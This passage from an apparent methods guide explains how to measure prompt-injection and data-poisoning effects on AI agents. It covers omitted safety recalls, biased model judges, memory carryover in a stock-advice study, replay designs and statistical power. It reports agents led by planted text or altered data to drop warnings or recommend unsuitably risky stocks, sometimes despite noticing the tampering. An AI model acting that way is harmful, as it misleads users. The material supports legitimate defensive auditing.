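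Keita and colleagues removed the same words from both recommendations, which matters because only the male résumés contained the word "strong". Removing each résumé's own words from its own recommendation would have deleted "strong" from the men's texts but left it in the women's, creating a gap even for a model that treated both alike. To test their filter, they pasted each man's recommendation into the woman's place and confirmed that the measured gap was exactly zero.

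A further experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive words. Both sets of cues affected salary estimates. With the descriptive words held fixed, the male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three of the four models, but they rarely had a detectable effect on the recommendation's warmth or assertiveness, which varied with the descriptive words.

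Echoing is a nuisance in a study of stereotypes, but it is a real effect in an injection audit. A user who reads that some earbuds sound "effortless" may be swayed whether the agent reached that judgment or copied it. Because copied praise and a changed judgment are different faults and may need different remedies, the evaluator should report the shift in wording with and without the echoed words.

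### Omission

An omission is harder to notice than a changed word because nothing in the answer marks it. Before the first run, the evaluator can list the facts a full answer should contain. For earbuds, the list might include the price, the battery life measured by independent testers, a known microphone fault and any safety recall. Each fact should appear in the saved documents and matter to the user's request. Coders who don't know which version produced an answer then mark each fact as present or absent.

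Here is an invented example. A user asks an agent to compare three named pairs of earbuds, one of which is under recall because its charging case can overheat. The evaluator runs each version 50 times. The agent mentions the recall in 45 runs of the comparison version and in 28 runs of the injected version:

$$\frac{28}{50} - \frac{45}{50} = 56\% - 90\% = -34 \text{ percentage points}$$

The passage caused the agent to omit a safety warning in about a third of runs. The agent also omitted the warning in five comparison runs, where the passage was absent. An evaluator who read only the injected answers might have attributed all 22 omissions to the passage, although about five would have been expected without it.

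Recording only whether an answer mentions a fact misses cases where the answer softens or distorts it. An answer that opens with the recall and one that mentions "a past charging issue, now resolved" would both count as mentioning it. Coders can instead mark each fact as stated correctly, softened or distorted, or left out. Their instructions should include sample answers for each mark, because coders can easily draw the line between a brief mention and a softened one differently for different versions.

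An agent that chooses what to read may omit the recall because it never opened the notice. The evaluator can check this in the log of tool calls. Suppose that among the 22 injected runs without the warning, the agent never opened the notice in 9, and read it but left the warning out in 13. The evaluator should report both figures as shares of all 50 runs, 18% and 26%. Comparing how often the agent passed the warning on only in runs where it read the notice could be unfair, because the injected passage may have affected which runs those are.

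### Why tone cannot be compared only among mentions

The same difficulty arises with tone. An answer that never mentions a product has no tone towards it, and comparing only the answers that do mention it can bias the comparison. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, explains why, using an experiment in which election officials received emails asking how to vote. They answered 70.5% of the emails with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The researchers also wanted to compare how friendly the replies were, but the name had affected who replied, so the officials who answered Latino senders might have been a friendlier group to begin with.

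Post-treatment bias is the distortion that comes from selecting cases by something the treatment has already affected. It is common in audit studies. Coppock reports that 7 of 20 experiments on legislators and 9 of 29 on employers had this problem.

An invented example shows how it could mislead an agent audit. Suppose there are 100 runs of each version, and coders rate the tone towards a brand from 0 to 10. In the comparison version, the agent mentions the brand in 30 runs, always warmly, with a score of 8. The planted passage leaves the tone of those runs alone but causes the agent to add a lukewarm mention, with a score of 5, in 20 others. The average tone among mentions in the injected version is

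$$\frac{30 \times 8 + 20 \times 5}{50} = 6.8$$

The passage added 20 mentions of the brand and made no warm mention cooler, but the evaluator would conclude that it made the agent 1.2 points cooler towards the brand.

The simplest remedy is to redefine the outcome so that every run has a value. Instead of averaging tone, the evaluator can measure the share of all runs that mention the brand favourably, counting runs that never mention it as not favourable. In the example, that share is 30% in both versions, while the share of runs with any mention rises from 30% to 50%. The evaluator can handle omissions the same way, by counting the runs in which the agent recommends a product without mentioning its recall. A run in which the agent drops the product then counts as having no unsafe recommendation, which is how the user would see it.

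Another remedy is to choose scenarios in which the agent always mentions the product, for example by having the user ask about it by name. Coppock notes that this requires a response rate of 100% in both groups, and that even then the assumption could be wrong. This remedy also changes what the audit measures, since a passage may have less influence on what the agent says about a product the user already has in mind.

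Auditors can also calculate the best and worst cases. In the invented example, if the passage never stops the agent from mentioning the brand, the 30 runs that would have mentioned it anyway are among the 50 injected runs with a mention. If they are the 30 warmest, their average is 8 and the passage had no effect on tone. If they are the 30 coolest, their average is (20 × 5 + 10 × 8)/30 = 6, and the effect is −2. The true effect is therefore between −2 and 0. But some passages suppress a brand, as Paeng found with Claude Opus 4.6, and unless we can assume the passage never does this, the data put no useful limit on the effect. Coppock's bounds for the friendliness of the emails ran from −66 to +65 percentage points.

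Coppock also compared only the 719 matched pairs in which both officials had replied, and found that friendliness dropped by 5.6 points. The drop was 6.1 points with the redefined outcome and 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant, in the naive comparison. Restricting the analysis to these pairs assumes that both officials would have replied to either name. The restriction helps even less with an agent, because two runs of one scenario in separate sessions are independent draws. In the invented example, keeping only the pairs in which both runs mention the brand would still give average scores of 8 and 6.8, and the same false drop of 1.2 points.

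### Errors by model judges

A program can find brand names and ranks, but tone, caveats and omissions usually need a reader. With thousands of answers, evaluators tend to give that job to another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how the judge's mistakes affect the result. Let $\theta$ be the true share of answers that mention the recall. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real mentions that it recognizes, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of answers without a mention that it marks correctly. The share that the judge reports is, on average,

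$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both versions, the last term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one version's measured rate from the other's, and the measured gap is the true gap times $(q_0 + q_1 - 1)$. With a judge of 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the 34-point drop in recall warnings would measure about 29 points, so the audit would understate the shift but get its direction right.

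The evaluator can correct for this by estimating both error rates from human-labelled answers, then solving the equation for $\theta$. These estimates add uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the evaluator needs about 200 labelled answers to narrow the confidence interval for a single rate to below ten percentage points, even with unlimited answers for the judge to score.

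Errors that differ between versions are more dangerous because they can create or hide a gap. Suppose the planted passage contains a claim that the earbuds are safe, and the agent sometimes repeats it without mentioning the recall. A careless judge may count any remark about safety as a warning. If it does so in 20% of the injected answers that lack a warning and in 2% of the comparison answers that lack one, and never misses a real warning, it will report warning rates of 64.8% and 90.2%, a drop of about 25 points instead of the actual 34. If the passage had caused no omissions, the same judge would have reported a small rise in warnings.

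Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a distortion like this in practice. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then received various follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with a language model, labelled unsupported claims. In a check of 288 answers, its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. That spread could be partly chance because there were so few answers per prompt.

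The clearer evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. A more careful rater found a difference of 2.3 points, which could easily have been zero. Because this rater was itself a language model, the comparison shows that the size of their disagreement depended on the prompt, but it doesn't show which of them was right. Crayton also tried to correct another comparison using error rates from 48 answers per prompt, but the interval ran from −15 to +20 points. He recommends checking the scorer on matched cases from both sides of the comparison the study will report.

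Asking a judge which of two answers is more favourable doesn't avoid the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the same bias affects win rates. Requiring two judges to agree, as the study of brand recommendations and user descriptions did, reduces false positives but makes the audit miss more real mentions. An answer that quotes the planted text also exposes the judge to it, so the text may influence the measurement as well as the agent. People should therefore label both answers in a random sample of matched pairs, with the version labels removed, and the evaluator should compare the gap they find with the gap the judge finds in the same pairs.

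## Shifts that build up over turns and through memory

Comparing two answers is fairly simple when an agent reads a fixed set of documents and replies once. It gets harder when an agent works in steps, because each step affects what the agent sees next. Suppose a planted passage about battery life leads an agent to search for battery tests, while in the comparison run it looks up prices. From then on, the agent reads different pages in the two runs. If it later rejects a pair of earbuds as too expensive, but only in the comparison run, the passage caused that difference by changing what the agent read. An evaluator who looked only at the later step might conclude instead that the passage had made the agent less sensitive to price.

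### After the first difference

Two runs can diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen at its first step, forcing it to choose another. At each of the next three steps, the actions in the original and altered runs matched in only 22% to 28% of pairs.

Some of this separation may have nothing to do with the change, since an agent that starts twice from the same point can act differently each time. *The Replay Gap* (2026) measured both effects by switching an agent to a different model partway through a task and comparing the result with a control that replayed the same history and kept the original model. It used the edit distance between sequences of actions, which is 0 when two runs do the same things. Average distances ranged across settings from 0.09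 to 0.72 for the controls and from 0.58 to 0.95 for the switched runs. In every setting, the switched runs had a higher average distance than their controls, but the two ranges overlap, so a distance of 0.6 can't be interpreted without a control from the same setting.

An evaluator can reduce this variation by reusing the random numbers behind the model's choice of words, as *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does when it reruns an agent with an edited request. This requires control over sampling, which hosted model providers may not offer.

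### Total, information and memory effects

A planted passage may influence a recommendation because the agent is reading it now, or because the agent saved something to memory after reading it earlier. The distinction matters for defence because a filter on incoming pages does not remove a false preference already in memory.

Let $V(i,m)$ be the share of turns with some outcome, such as an unsuitable recommendation. Let $i$ be 1 if the agent is reading altered information and 0 if the information is clean. Let $m$ be 1 if its memory comes from a session with altered information and 0 if it comes from a clean session. Then

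$$\text{total effect} = V(1,1) - V(0,0)$$

$$\text{direct effect of information} = V(1,0) - V(0,0)$$

$$\text{effect carried by memory} = V(0,1) - V(0,0)$$

The total effect is the difference between a fully altered session and a clean one. To measure the direct effect, auditors alter what the agent reads but give it the memory it would have had in a clean session. To measure the memory effect, they leave what the agent reads clean but give it the memory it would have had in an altered session.

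Ordinary pairs of runs provide only $V(1,1)$ and $V(0,0)$. To get the other two quantities, the evaluator must copy the memory from one session into the other at every turn. The direct and memory effects may not add up to the total effect. If either one is enough to make a recommendation unsuitable, their combined effect will be smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

### A paired study of financial advice

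In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to agents that recommend stocks. They took ten users from a dataset of advisory conversations and replayed 23 turns for each, once with clean tool data and once with altered data. At each turn, the agent received the user's message, looked up market data and news, and ranked a few stocks. It also updated a short record of the user's risk tolerance, goals and constraints, and the software added the agent's latest picks to that record. A fresh agent handled each turn, with this record as its memory.

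The altered data reversed the risk scores of ten stocks, so that the safest appeared riskiest, and changed their volatility and expected returns to match. It also included a high-risk fund disguised as a safe one and three misleading news headlines. The false scores are closer to misinformation than to injection, because a market-data feed is the right source for such figures. The headlines are the closest the study comes to planted text. The market tool also sorted stocks by how well their scores suited the user, so reversing the scores moved risky stocks up the list for cautious users. Some of the effect may come from this reordering.

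The first version of the study, from March 2026, covered seven models. Wu and colleagues scored each ranking with NDCG, a standard measure of how well a list agrees with a reference ranking, with most weight on the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.744 with clean data and 0.723 with altered data. The study's main measure divided each user's altered-data score by their clean-data score and averaged these ratios across users. By that measure, none of the seven models lost more than about 1%. But with altered data, the agents recommended at least one stock too risky for the user's stated tolerance in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model.

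NDCG did not detect this because the reference rankings did not penalize unsuitable risk. When Wu and colleagues gave unsuitable stocks no credit, the altered sessions' scores fell to between 51% and 74% of the clean score.

The altered data accounts for only part of the 65% to 93% range, because agents with clean data also recommended something unsuitable in 46% to 78% of turns. Six of the ten stocks were too risky for a user with low tolerance, one such stock was enough to make the whole list count as unsuitable, and some users in the recorded conversations chose riskier stocks than their stated tolerance allowed. For Claude Sonnet, the altered data raised the rate by 14.3 percentage points, from 78.3% to 92.6%.

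Wu and colleagues then swapped the memory records between Claude Sonnet's sessions. The table shows how often it recommended an unsuitable stock.

| | Memory from the clean session | Memory from the altered session |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Altered data | 94.8% | 92.6% |

The information Claude Sonnet was reading at the time is enough to explain the whole rise in unsuitable recommendations. The direct effect of that information is 94.8 − 78.3 = 16.5 points, and the effect carried by memory is 83.0 − 78.3 = 4.7 points. Their sum exceeds the total rise of 14.3 points by 6.9 points. When the current data were altered, also using the memory from the altered session lowered the rate by 2.2 points. Differences this small may be chance, since repeating the fully altered sessions at temperature zero gave a rate of 94.8%, compared with 92.6% in the original sessions.

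Wu and colleagues summarize this by noting that altered data with clean memory reproduced more than 95% of the full attack's violations. The differences between rates support the same conclusion better than that percentage does, because even the clean sessions had 85% as many violations as the fully altered ones.

One user's conversation shows how memory could still add to a shift. At the first turn, the two sessions had the same record and differed only in their recommendations. By the third turn, the record in the altered session included the agent's own risky picks. The agent treated them as evidence that the user accepted more risk and raised the user's risk tolerance from low to moderate. The clean session made that change at turn 12, when the altered session moved to high, and the gap lasted until the end. A feedback loop is plausible, but this is only one pair of sessions, and two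 clean sessions might also have diverged.

Both sessions used the user's messages from the recorded conversation, regardless of what the agent had just recommended. This keeps the sessions comparable, but the study's total effect leaves out how a user would react to altered advice. A real user might correct the agent by objecting to a speculative stock, or might buy the stock and ask for more.

### How much of the drift was chance

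Wu and colleagues also measured "drift", a weighted average of Kendall and Jaccard distance between the two sessions' lists. Such distances need a baseline from two clean sessions, which the study provides for five of the seven models. The three models that the researchers ran on their own machines produced identical results in repeated clean sessions, so their baseline was zero. The baseline was 0.174 for Claude Sonnet and 0.230 for GPT-5.2. The study did not repeat the clean session for either Mistral model, one of which had the largest drift, at 0.670.

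Subtracting Claude Sonnet's baseline changes how several of its results look:

| Session compared with the clean session | Drift | Drift minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clean repeat | 0.174 | 0 |
| Misleading headlines only | 0.176 | 0.002 |
| Clean data, altered session's memory | 0.186 | 0.012 |
| Risk scores moved by at most one point, with milder changes to other figures | 0.233 | 0.059 |
| Altered data, clean session's memory | 0.314 | 0.140 |
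| All alterations | 0.384 | 0.210 |

The full attack clearly exceeds the baseline, but the headlines alone do not. Wu and colleagues report that the headlines caused significant drift on their own, but they tested whether the drift was greater than zero, and two clean sessions would almost certainly pass that test too. The headlines also left the rate of unsuitable recommendations nearly unchanged, at 78.7%. They may still have had a small effect, which the evaluator could look for by counting how often each promoted stock appeared in the list.

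Wu and colleagues concluded that the effects of the alterations overlap, but their data give no good reason to think so once the baseline is accounted for. Reversed scores, changed figures and headlines produced separate drifts of 0.224, 0.240 and 0.176. These add up to 0.640, well above the 0.384 for the full attack, but the sum counts ordinary variation three times. Subtracting the baseline from each drift leaves a total of 0.118 for the separate alterations and 0.210 for the full attack. The subtraction is rough, because chance variation and a real effect do not simply add in a distance measure, and the full attack also included the disguised fund.

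The full attack was deliberately extreme, and a simple check against known risk scores would have detected it on every turn. The milder version in the table, which had no headlines or disguised fund, produced a little over a quarter of the full attack's drift above baseline. Yet Claude Sonnet's rate of unsuitable recommendations under the milder attack was 93.9%, slightly higher than under the full one. That rate was close to its ceiling and did not measure how unsuitable the stocks were. A severity-weighted measure did separate the two attacks, rising from 1.38 in clean sessions to 1.55 under the mild attack and 1.65 under the full one.

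### Turns with equal memory

The memory swap covered only Claude Sonnet. As a shortcut for all seven models, Wu and colleagues selected the turns on which both sessions happened to have the same memory, and treated the drift on those turns as the effect of current information. Claude Sonnet's memories matched on 101 of 230 turns. Drift on those turns was 0.389, about the same as the overall 0.384, which would suggest that memory contributed nothing.

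This has the same flaw as comparing tone only among answers that mention a product. The altered data influence whether the memories match, so the matching turns may be unusual. For example, the agent may leave the record unchanged mainly when the user's request is straightforward. Wu and colleagues checked for this and found that matching turns were spread throughout the conversations but were not typical in every respect. The riskiness of Claude Sonnet's recommendations differed more between sessions on matching turns than on other turns (0.89 against 0.70 points on the risk scale), while the riskiness of Qwen3-32B's differed less (0.71 against 0.98).

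"Same memory" probably also meant that two records had the same risk tolerance, goals and constraints, even if the agent's recent picks differed. Claude Sonnet's recommendations differed on 92% of matching turns, so records that included the picks could hardly have matched so often. Yet those picks led the agent to raise one user's risk tolerance.

The memory swap avoids this selection because it uses the clean session's memory on every turn. For Claude Sonnet, it gave a drift of 0.314, compared with 0.389 for the shortcut, so the shortcut seems to have overstated how much of the drift came from current information.

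### Whether the agents noticed

Wu and colleagues searched the agents' reasoning on 1,563 altered turns for expressions of doubt and reported that no agent had explicitly questioned the data. In the same version of the study, they mention that Claude Sonnet noticed the reversed scores on about five turns but accepted them anyway. They point out that the agents had been built to rely on their tools, so their lack of doubt was unsurprising.

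The later version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight models and 1,840 altered turns. Unsuitable recommendations appeared in 65% to 99% of those turns. The abstract now reports rare detections, on about 2% of Claude Sonnet's turns, which did not change the recommendations. Another listing on the conference's website still has the older wording, that no agent pushed back on any turn.

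The later version also adds an experiment that matters more than this correction. A check based on one leading model's own knowledge flagged the altered data on 99% to 100% of turns, but the model's recommendations were no more suitable overall. Detection did not help Claude Opus 4.6 in Paeng's earbud study either. A warning in an agent's reasoning is therefore not evidence that its recommendation was unaffected.

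### Three ways to pair runs

An evaluator can pair the runs of a multi-step agent in three main ways, which answer different questions.

| Design | What the evaluator does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free-running pair | Starts both versions from the same state and lets each run to the end | How much does the passage change the final result? |
| Replay from a shared history | Repeats a recorded run up to one step, then continues with and without the passage | How much does it matter that the agent meets the passage at this point? |
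| Memory swap | Keeps the current information the same and changes only the saved memory | How much of the effect does memory carry into later turns? |

Free-running pairs are closest to what a user would experience. They work well for comparing final outcomes, such as which earbuds the agent recommends, but poorly for comparing individual steps, because by the eighth step one run may be checking prices while the other is still reading reviews.

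Replay is better for finding where an effect begins. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a search experiment that deletes one of ten documents at one step, reuses the recorded history up to that point and lets the agent continue, repeating this for every document and every search step. *Bridge Evidence* attributes anything the agent does differently afterwards to the missing document "and to nothing else". That is justified only if the agent would have repeated itself exactly with the document still there, and the controls in *The Replay Gap* often did not repeat exactly.

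The evaluator should therefore continue several times from the same point, both with and without the passage. Rerunning one step also redraws every later random choice, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the result of each change as a range of possible outcomes. Some settings need few repeats. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) compared letting an agent continue with intervening. Repeating both options five times changed which action was best at only 4.2% of the decision points tested in one simulated environment and 8.3% in another.

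The replayed history also has to match the original. *Calibration Is Not Control* discards any replay that departs from the recorded run, and *The Replay Gap* found one mismatch in 11,702 repeated actions. In a physics simulation, *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) saves and restores an exact copy of the state, so both branches have the same past. A hotel-booking agent's run on live websites can't be saved and restored this way, which is another reason to use stored pages. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) cautions that even with an exact copy, researchers must state their assumptions, repeats and possible confounders before drawing causal conclusions.

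A replay from one history is weak evidence about others. If a passage works only after an earlier page has changed the agent's memory, replays from clean histories will miss its effect. The evaluator should sample several histories, including some in which the agent has already read planted text.

A memory swap works only if the evaluator can read and overwrite the memory and nothing else carries information forward. If the agent also keeps old messages or files, these will still reflect the original session. The swap can also create combinations that rarely occur naturally, such as a record of risky picks attached to a conversation in which the agent never made them.

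### When memory outlasts the pair

Persistent memory can also distort an audit by carrying text from one pair into the next. Suppose a passage raises a brand's inclusion rate from 30% to 50%, and each injected run has a 10% chance of leaving a lasting note that has the same effect. If all runs share one account, the chance that the memory is still clean after 20 injected runs is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The expected rate in the next comparison run is then

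$$0.12 \times 30\% + 0.88 \times 50\% = 47.6\%$$

The measured effect has shrunk from 20 points to about 2, even though the passage is as influential as before. Pooling early and late pairs would give a figure between the two that describes neither a first exposure nor a lasting one.

Giving each version its own account keeps the injection from affecting the comparison runs, but the injected account still accumulates notes, so its twentieth run measures the effect of 20 exposures. That may be worth knowing about an agent that visits the same shop every week, but the evaluator should report it as a cumulative effect. To measure the effect of a single exposure, the evaluator has to reset the agent fully before every run, as in the basic protocol.

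Repeating a few comparison runs at the end of the audit is a useful check. If the brand's inclusion rate has risen since the first runs, the reset may have left some memory in place, or the provider may have updated the model. Running the same comparison version in a new account helps to tell these apart, because an update would affect that account too, while leftover memory would not.

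## Repeated runs, paired tests and statistical power

An agent's answers vary even when every run starts from the same clean state. So an evaluator needs to know how large a gap between the injected and comparison versions could arise by chance, and how many runs it takes to detect a gap that matters.

### Sources of variation

| Source | What varies | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model picks its words partly at random | Run each version many times |
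| Wording | Users phrase the same request differently | Use several phrasings |
| Scenario | Tasks, documents and options differ | Use many scenarios |
| Model | Models respond differently to the same passage | Report each model separately |
| Time | The provider changes a hosted model | Interleave the two versions |

Repeating a run averages out only the first of these. Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove it, because the model then always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores can change slightly from one run to the next. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at temperature zero, alone and in batches with other requests. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer diverged from the original at the 58th token. It did not change in the three larger batches, so the test shows that answers can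 vary at temperature zero but not how often they do.

The cause is rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the software may group the additions differently when the batch size changes. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the model picks. An agent may then type a different search query and read different pages. The type and number of processors also matter, although more precise arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation in the tests in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

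Lowering the temperature also changes what the audit measures. Suppose a model's answer depends on a single token. At temperature zero, a passage that raises a brand's chance from 20% to 40% would have no effect, while one that raises it from 45% to 55% would change every answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this may only shift the variance from within questions to between them. In his example, questions have chances of a "true" answer spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce that variance.

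Changes to hosted models are harder to see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 189 hosted models. The researchers sent each model a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months, tracked the probabilities of the first token in each reply, and found more than 35 likely changes. A general model name doesn't guarantee a fixed version, because the provider can point it at a new one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine developers examined offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. An evaluator should request a dated version and record it with every run.

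### McNemar's test

Suppose the outcome is whether the target brand makes the top two. Every matched pair then falls into one of four cells:

| | Comparison version: recommended | Comparison version: not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| **Injected version: recommended** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Injected version: not recommended** | $c$ | $d$ |

With $n$ pairs, the inclusion rate is $(a+b)/n$ in the injected version and $(a+c)/n$ in the comparison version. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $a$ and leaves $(b-c)/n$, the same formula used for the gap in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues.

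Only the discordant pairs, $b$ and $c$, show the direction of the effect. The other pairs still affect its estimated size because they count towards $n$.

McNemar's test asks whether the discordant pairs lean one way more than chance would explain. If the passage has no effect on the inclusion rate, a discordant pair is equally likely to fall in either cell, like a coin toss. Among $b+c$ tosses, the expected value of $b$ is $(b+c)/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}/2$. The distance of $b$ from its expected value, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

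$$z = \frac{b - (b+c)/2}{\sqrt{b+c}/2} = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A $z$ value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. In that audit, $z$ is 13.7 for GPT-3.5-turbo and −0.7 for GPT-oss-120b, which had twice as many discordant pairs, but they were split almost evenly between the two directions.

When there are few discordant pairs, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. Five discordant pairs cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, because even if all five go the same way, the two-sided probability is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.25%. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, calculated the power of a planned test of whether language models refuse requests about some Iraqi social groups more often than others. With 15 discordant pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an asymmetry only if at least 84% of such pairs tend to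 go the same way. With 25, the required share falls to 77%.

McNemar's test compares two versions on a yes-or-no outcome. For audits with more versions, *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) gives power calculations for Cochran's Q test, an extension of McNemar's. It also covers the Stuart-Maxwell test, which an evaluator could use when the outcome has several categories, such as which brand came first.

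### How many pairs an audit needs

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Let $g$ be the share of pairs in which only the injected version recommends the brand (gains) and $l$ the share in which only the comparison version does (losses). A standard formula, due to Connor, gives the number of independent pairs needed:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{g+l} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{g+l-(g-l)^2}\right)^2}{(g-l)^2}$$

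For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

Suppose a passage raises a brand's inclusion rate from 30% to 40%. These two rates don't determine the answer, because many combinations of gains and losses give a difference of 10 points. If gains occur in 28% of pairs and losses in 18%, the evaluator needs about 359 pairs:

$$n = \frac{(1.96\sqrt{0.46} + 0.84\sqrt{0.45})^2}{0.10^2} \approx 359$$

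If gains occur in 12% of pairs and losses in 2%, about 108 are enough:

$$n = \frac{(1.96\sqrt{0.14} + 0.84\sqrt{0.13})^2}{0.10^2} \approx 108$$

In the first case, an evaluator repeats one scenario in fresh sessions. The two runs in each pair are then independent, so gains occur in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of pairs and losses in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. An ordinary unpaired test would need about 356 runs of each version, so pairing does not reduce the number of runs needed.

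Pairing helps when scenarios differ in their base rates. Suppose the agent never recommends the brand in half of the scenarios and always recommends it in a quarter of them, whatever the page contains. In the remaining quarter, the passage raises the brand's chance from 20% to 60%. The overall rates are again 30% and 40%, but only the last group can produce discordant pairs. In that group, 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of pairs are gains and 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% are losses. These make up 12% and 2% of all pairs. If each pair comes from a different scenario, 108 scenarios are enough.

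Vuolo and colleagues observe that power falls as the share of discordant pairs approaches one, and that researchers can rarely predict this share before a study. In a field experiment, two applications to one employer can affect each other, so if employers' base rates hardly differ, it may be better to skip matching and send one application each to twice as many employers. Matching adds almost no work when evaluating an agent, but it is safer to plan for independent draws, as in the first calculation, unless a pilot shows a clear benefit from pairing.

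The required number of pairs also rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. With independent draws and a base rate of 30%, detecting a 20-point rise takes about 96 pairs, and detecting a 5-point rise takes about 1,380. With 50 runs per version, as Paeng used for two of the Claude models, an audit has 80% power to detect a rise from 30% only if the rise is at least roughly 28 points.

### A thousand runs on ten scenarios

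The formula assumes that pairs are independent, but pairs from the same scenario are not independent if the evaluator wants to generalize to other scenarios. Suppose the evaluator runs each version of ten scenarios 50 times, making 1,000 runs or 500 pairs. If the passage works in a quarter of all scenarios, as in the example above, a set of ten could easily contain one susceptible scenario or four. The average effect in the set would then be 4 points with one or 16 with four, however many times the evaluator repeated the runs.

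The variance of the estimated effect has two parts. With $S$ scenarios and $R$ pairs in each, it is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{SR}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the true effect between scenarios and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between pairs within a scenario. In the example these are 0.03 and 0.10. The standard error is therefore 5.7 percentage points, whereas an evaluator who treated the 500 pairs as independent would report 1.6.

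The intraclass correlation, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between scenarios. Treating clustered pairs as independent understates the variance by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (R-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is 0.23 and the design effect is 12.3, so the 500 pairs are worth about 41 independent ones.

A company that cares only about those ten scenarios can drop the first part of the variance, which leaves a standard error of 1.4 points. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems with two prompts. Intervals that pooled all of a model's runs were typically about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the original 99. With correct intervals for new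 problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

Agents are often less consistent on some tasks than others. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools and several steps. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the agent and the difficulty of the questions. Evaluators can't use these figures for a prompt-injection audit, because the figures describe how often an agent is right, not how much a passage changes its answers. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also notes that pooling different kinds of task can raise the correlation above its value for any one kind. A pilot with the audit's own passage and scenarios is a better guide.

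Rewording a request does not create a new scenario either. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether further training had changed models' behaviour, using 30 questions on each of two topics and six paraphrases of each question. He treated the question as the independent unit because answers to paraphrases of the same question are likely to be similar. Similarly, results from twenty earbud scenarios with different brands may resemble one another more than they resemble results from a hotel scenario, so the evaluator may need to treat the whole product category as a cluster.

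### Cluster bootstrap or mixed model

A cluster bootstrap is usually the simplest way to calculate a confidence interval that allows for clustering. A program draws scenarios at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original audit. Each time it draws a scenario, it includes all of that scenario's pairs. It then calculates the average effect across the whole sample. The program repeats this process several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

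Kaplan used 10,000 repetitions and checked the method with a placebo contrast, comparing two sets of answers from the same model. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, matching the 5% expected by chance.

A mixed model is more useful when scenarios, wordings and models overlap, when some scenarios have many more runs than others, or when the evaluator wants to estimate how much the effect varies. For a yes-or-no outcome, a simple version is

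$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + u_s + (\beta + v_s)Z$$

where $P$ is the chance that the agent recommends the brand and $Z$ is 1 for the injected version and 0 for the comparison version. The term $u_s$ lets scenarios differ in their base rates, and $v_s$ lets them differ in their response to the passage. Leaving out $v_s$ assumes that the passage has the same effect everywhere on this scale, which can make the interval much too narrow. The evaluator should also convert the result back into percentage points, because few readers can interpret $\beta$ directly. With only three or four models, it makes more sense to estimate a separate effect for each than to treat them as a random sample of all models.

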